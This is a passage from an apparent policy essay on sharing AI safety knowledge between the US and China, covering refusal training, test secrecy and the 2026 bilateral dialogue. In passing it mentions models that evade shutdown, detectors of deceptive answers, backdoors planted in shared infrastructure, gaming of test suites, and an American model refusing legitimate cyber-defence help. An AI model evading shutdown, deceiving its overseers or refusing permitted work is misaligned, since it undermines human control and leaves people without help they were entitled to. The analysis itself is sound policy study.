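| Shanghai risk framework | 22 months after Anthropic's first policy | Resemblance, plus reuse of British testing software | Thresholds and tests | A company's commitment to act on the results | No |
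| Warnings in TC260's 2026 framework | 2 months for the newest example | Resemblance in unusual details | Examples of dangerous behaviour | The names of the sources | No |

Chinese developers put the three training methods into products and described at least two of them in detail. The three policy items, which customers would not notice and which could delay a release, so far exist mainly as pledges and advice. Chinese companies have also mostly left out thresholds, a promise to stop and a public list of principles, all of which outsiders could use to hold them to account.

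The speed of uptake is less informative. Policy documents can incorporate new research quickly because writing them doesn't require chips. For training methods, the time between publication and adoption overstates how much time sharing could have saved, because companies had less reason to copy RLHF before ChatGPT succeeded.

The six cases are a small sample, and they make uptake look more common than it is because a published safety idea that every Chinese developer ignored would not appear in the table. We also can't tell from them whether uptake depends on commercial value or on the type of knowledge, because the three items that help the product are all techniques and the three that don't are all policies. Safe RLHF is a partial check, since it is a technique meant to reduce harm and Zhipu cited it but did not adopt it. This suggests that commercial value is the explanation, though cost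 and complexity could also have put Zhipu off.

### Does open publication make sharing cheap?

Chinese companies already get the knowledge from papers, so supporters of sharing could argue that it would give away little, and opponents could argue that it would be pointless. Both are right about published work. Alibaba could already read the DPO paper in 2024, for example, so getting a copy from the American government would have made no difference to either of them.

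Neither conclusion extends to results that laboratories have kept to themselves. A laboratory may have withheld a result because it was embarrassing, because nobody had time to write it up, or because it was valuable to competitors. The downside of sharing a result depends on why it was withheld, which is hard to infer from the spread of openly published papers.

Help with using a published method falls somewhere in between. An engineer who had already run RLHF could probably have warned Zhipu in an afternoon about the problems it later had to solve itself. The advice would have revealed no secrets, but it would have saved Zhipu time, and the main result would have been a better chatbot.

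Supporters can reply that withheld knowledge gets out anyway, through people changing jobs, distillation or rediscovery. But these channels seem to work better for commercially valuable knowledge. The accusations of distillation, for example, mainly concern skills such as coding and reasoning, not Claude's refusals. A laboratory's private safety work may be less likely to reach China by accident than its private capabilities work, so deliberate sharing could contribute more than the record of published methods suggests.

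### Do developers already take what they want?

A more sceptical argument is that Chinese developers have already taken the safety knowledge they want and would ignore the rest. The best evidence is that both versions of the Chinese pledges left out the Seoul text's thresholds. More explanation from abroad would probably not have changed that.

But the argument assumes that everything useful is on offer, and at least three kinds of safety knowledge are largely private.

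Developers and government testers have good reasons to keep some tests secret. If the questions are online, a model may see them in training and score well from memory. An attacker can also learn from tests on weapons or hacking. But secrecy prevents other developers from reproducing the results. Zhipu can read in CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 never refused a long exploit-writing task, but it needs those tasks or close substitutes to find out whether a later model has improved.

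A developer that wants a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones has to decide how many examples of each to use, when to add them, and how to keep later reasoning training from undoing this behavior. Published reports rarely include these training details. They would have been useful to Tencent if it wanted to prevent the collapse in its models' refusals.

Companies learn from incidents in which their models misbehave in internal tests, even when nobody outside the company is harmed. TC260 appears to have used reports on the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that Chinese officials pay attention to this kind of information. Outsiders can't know how many smaller incidents companies keep private.

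Western laboratories also publish less about training than they did in 2022. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its March 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Chalkidis found the same decline in what developers disclose about human feedback. However, Chinese developers can now read more about how Western laboratories want their models to behave. Anthropic put a new constitution for Claude into the public domain in January 2026, as OpenAI had done with its Model Spec.

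If that continues, the claim that sharing adds little will become weaker every year, though it could still be true of a particular recipient. For example, sharing a test with Shanghai AI Laboratory might improve the laboratory's research without influencing any company's decision to release a model. The laboratory seems a natural partner because it trains large models and runs OpenCompass, an evaluation platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But Paul Triolo, who attended Shanghai's 2026 AI conference for the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its results affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would test.

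### Would sharing strengthen a rival?

The three training methods solidly support this objection. RLHF made both OpenAI's and Zhipu's models more useful, and Alibaba came to use DPO mainly for subjects such as mathematics and code. Anyone who had shared these methods to improve safety would also have helped Chinese companies build better products.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, describes several ways safety research can have uses beyond safety. RLHF is inherently dual-use because it trains a model towards whatever its raters reward, including Communist Party ideology. A test that measures how well a model carries out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more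 efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips.

RAND also worries that a rival might take more risks with a model it trusted more, as a driver might go faster because the car has seatbelts and good brakes. Its historical example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. According to RAND, the United States shared these locks with the Soviet Union to make an accidental or rogue launch less likely. American officials were reluctant to share them with Pakistan because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A Chinese army that considered its AI reliable might likewise use it in more dangerous places before it was reliable enough for them.

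*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite case. It considers what the United States should do if it develops a better way to detect deceptive answers. The essay argues that if the United States classifies the method, its rivals will carry on with less safe systems and the danger that somebody loses control will stay the same. If it publishes the method, everyone becomes safer and the United States keeps its lead, because alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models. The essay concludes that publication "costs nothing strategically".

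Companies adopted RLHF largely because it helps them build better products, so the essay's claim that alignment methods don't do this is too strong. In an aside, the essay grants that RLHF improves both alignment and capability, and suggests removing the details that matter for capability before publication. This would be difficult for RLHF or DPO, because the same algorithm serves both purposes and only the data differ. A laboratory could share only its refusal data, which would do little to improve a model's coding, but a hostile user could still reverse the labels.

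The essay is more convincing about tools that mainly observe a model, such as monitoring systems and red-teaming results. The detector of deceptive answers in its own example is probably one of these, but a developer can still use it to improve a product by training the model against the detector.

The objection therefore has to be settled separately for each kind of knowledge. The Oxford-led paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperation in four areas of research. It considers whether cooperation would advance capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table combines its main points with RAND's.

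| Kind of knowledge | Main danger in sharing it |
|---|---|
| RLHF and similar training methods | They make the rival's models more useful |
| Interpretability | It can inspire more efficient models |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | They can reveal sensitive information about weapons or become training material |
| Jointly built infrastructure | A partner can plant a backdoor |
| Verification mechanisms and protocols | Lower than in other areas, so particularly suitable for cooperation |
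| Risk management, red lines and incident reporting | Little technical leakage, though they may encourage overconfidence |

Verification mechanisms let one side check that the other is keeping an agreement. The precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for checking compliance with nuclear agreements while their governments remained rivals. The comparison is limited because the superpowers were negotiating over test bans, while China and the United States have no comparable AI treaty to verify. Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits to later work, so their result can't show that verification research is the most useful thing to share.

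RAND prefers the last row of the table, the knowledge that is safest to share, but in these cases Chinese companies have adopted that knowledge least seriously. A government that shares only what cannot help a competitor should therefore expect modest results.

The standard reply is that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most technical secrets themselves. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress accelerates. CAISI put the American lead at about eight months in May 2026. A shared method that saved Chinese developers two months overall would remove a quarter of that lead, though no single safety technique is likely to save them that much time.

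American companies and researchers can benefit from capable Chinese models too. Kristy Loke, also writing for the Asia Society, points out that defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after the attack on Hugging Face because an American model had refused to help with cyber defence. This one case doesn't outweigh the military concern.

### Is the obstacle incentive or knowledge?

Tencent's sharp drop in refusals suggests that some Chinese developers know how to make a model safer and don't always do so. Alvin Wang Graylin's account of conversations in Shanghai in July 2026, also published by the Asia Society, supports this reading. Chinese laboratories told him that they follow government rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information. He found that the laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control over AI. If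 he is right, a laboratory that received a better test for deceptive models would have little reason to run it.

The laboratories reply that American chip controls leave them less computing power for testing. Several people Graylin met argued that if safety were a real American priority, the United States would give China more access to chips. But Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they use through partners abroad, so their shortage is relative.

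Part of the complaint is more persuasive. Graylin reports that moving models to Chinese chips takes a lot of engineering time, and engineers can't spend that time on safety. However, a laboratory with more chips might use them to train a larger model rather than for testing.

These were informal conversations with unnamed people at a trade conference, so they can't show how common the attitude is. Triolo attended the same event and was more optimistic afterward. He believes Chinese views on safety have changed a great deal since 2025, and notes that the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, has traditionally referred to public order more than to dangerous AI. The two accounts are compatible if the change has reached research institutes and standards bodies but not yet the companies. TC260's September framework, which gives examples of models that evade shutdown, fits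 that interpretation.

The incentive argument also has a weakness that favours sharing. A company that treats safety as compliance will do what the rules require, so it is better to share knowledge with the people who write the rules than with the companies. TC260 and CAICT already read Western work, though not always the latest version. A short briefing would have corrected CAICT's outdated account of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework without revealing anything secret. If China goes ahead with its mandatory standard for AI agents, companies will need tests for the behaviour it covers, and good tests would be more useful before the standard is final than after.

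This approach could also aid political censorship, which Chinese regulators enforce, because techniques for finding a model's weaknesses can find politically unwelcome answers as easily as bomb recipes. Graylin acknowledged the related concern that cooperation could lend legitimacy to content rules that the United States opposes. He thought proposals about criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a better chance of success than proposals about loss of control. His advice predates TC260's new framework and may already be too pessimistic about loss of control, but shared tests for misuse would also be easier to keep separate from politics.

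RAND gives another reason not to wait until incentives improve. It argues that American and Soviet experts could cooperate on nuclear locks partly because they already knew each other, and that cooperation with China and Pakistan was harder because they lacked such earlier contact. If a serious accident suddenly made Chinese companies care about loss of control, their engineers and officials would need to know whom to contact.

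The United States might also learn from such contact. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system should work.

### Restricting publication instead

Anyone who finds the capability objection decisive has to consider what publishing less would achieve. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Stanford had kept their methods secret, Chinese developers would probably have produced worse chatbots for a time, but it is hard to say how long, since they might soon have found similar methods themselves. Restrictions imposed now would also come too late for everything in the first three rows of the comparison.

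Restrictions on publishing alignment research would hurt Western researchers immediately. Even Meta used other laboratories' published comparisons for Llama 2, and university groups depend on such data more because they can't hire hundreds of annotators. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who expects that American restrictions on publishing would lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere and would slow innovation in the United States. Her prediction is untested but plausible, because careers in the field depend on papers and many researchers in American laboratories come from abroad, including from China.

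Secrecy would also make alignment research less reliable, because outsiders can't find flaws in a method they have never seen. A company that used a method in secret on one family of models might never discover a failure like GRPO's on Qwen3-4B.

Narrow restrictions are much easier to justify. Working exploits, unrepaired weaknesses in a company's defences, and questions that show how to make a pathogen more dangerous help attackers considerably but are of little use to most alignment researchers. Laboratories already withhold such material. Delaying a paper for a few months, a milder option than suppressing it, would preserve some of the lead that RAND values but would delay independent checks by the same amount.

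*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* predicts that governments will take over the development of the most advanced AI and classify alignment research along with the rest of the work. That would end the open publication that made all six cases possible. The essay argues that state agencies won't publish voluntarily, so democratic institutions should force them to. It also proposes mutual inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but doesn't explain who would force the Chinese government to reciprocate.

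Several people in Shanghai raised a related idea, telling Graylin unprompted that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the IAEA. Under a more modest proposal from one conference session, each country would keep its own rules but recognize the other's test results, use shared test suites and describe incidents in the same terms. The precedent for this proposal was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions and misunderstandings while remaining adversaries.

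A developer could train its model on the questions in a shared test suite, just as it could with a published one. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping a second, comparable set private and checking whether a model does suspiciously worse on it. The political problem is harder. The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and Graylin doubts that Washington has the officials or the domestic support to carry one out.

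### The November 2026 dialogue

The two governments have at least begun to discuss testing. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). Within a week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

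Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, came closest to announcing deliberate sharing. In a speech on 10 November, he said that both countries expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports. He did not say which practices he meant. Sharing general advice on how to organize a test would do the United States almost no harm. The questions and software behind CAISI's evaluations would be much more useful to a Chinese developer and much more sensitive.

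Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions exchanging testing practices. Trump called minimal safeguards a good thing but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

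At about the same time, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's most advanced training largely depends on such access, so the laboratories that blame chip controls for their limited testing now have another grievance.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri had argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement on testing practices since then. Expectations had been low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China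 AI safety talks*, considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Exchanging testing methods would require much less, and officials could begin with tests that both countries have already published.
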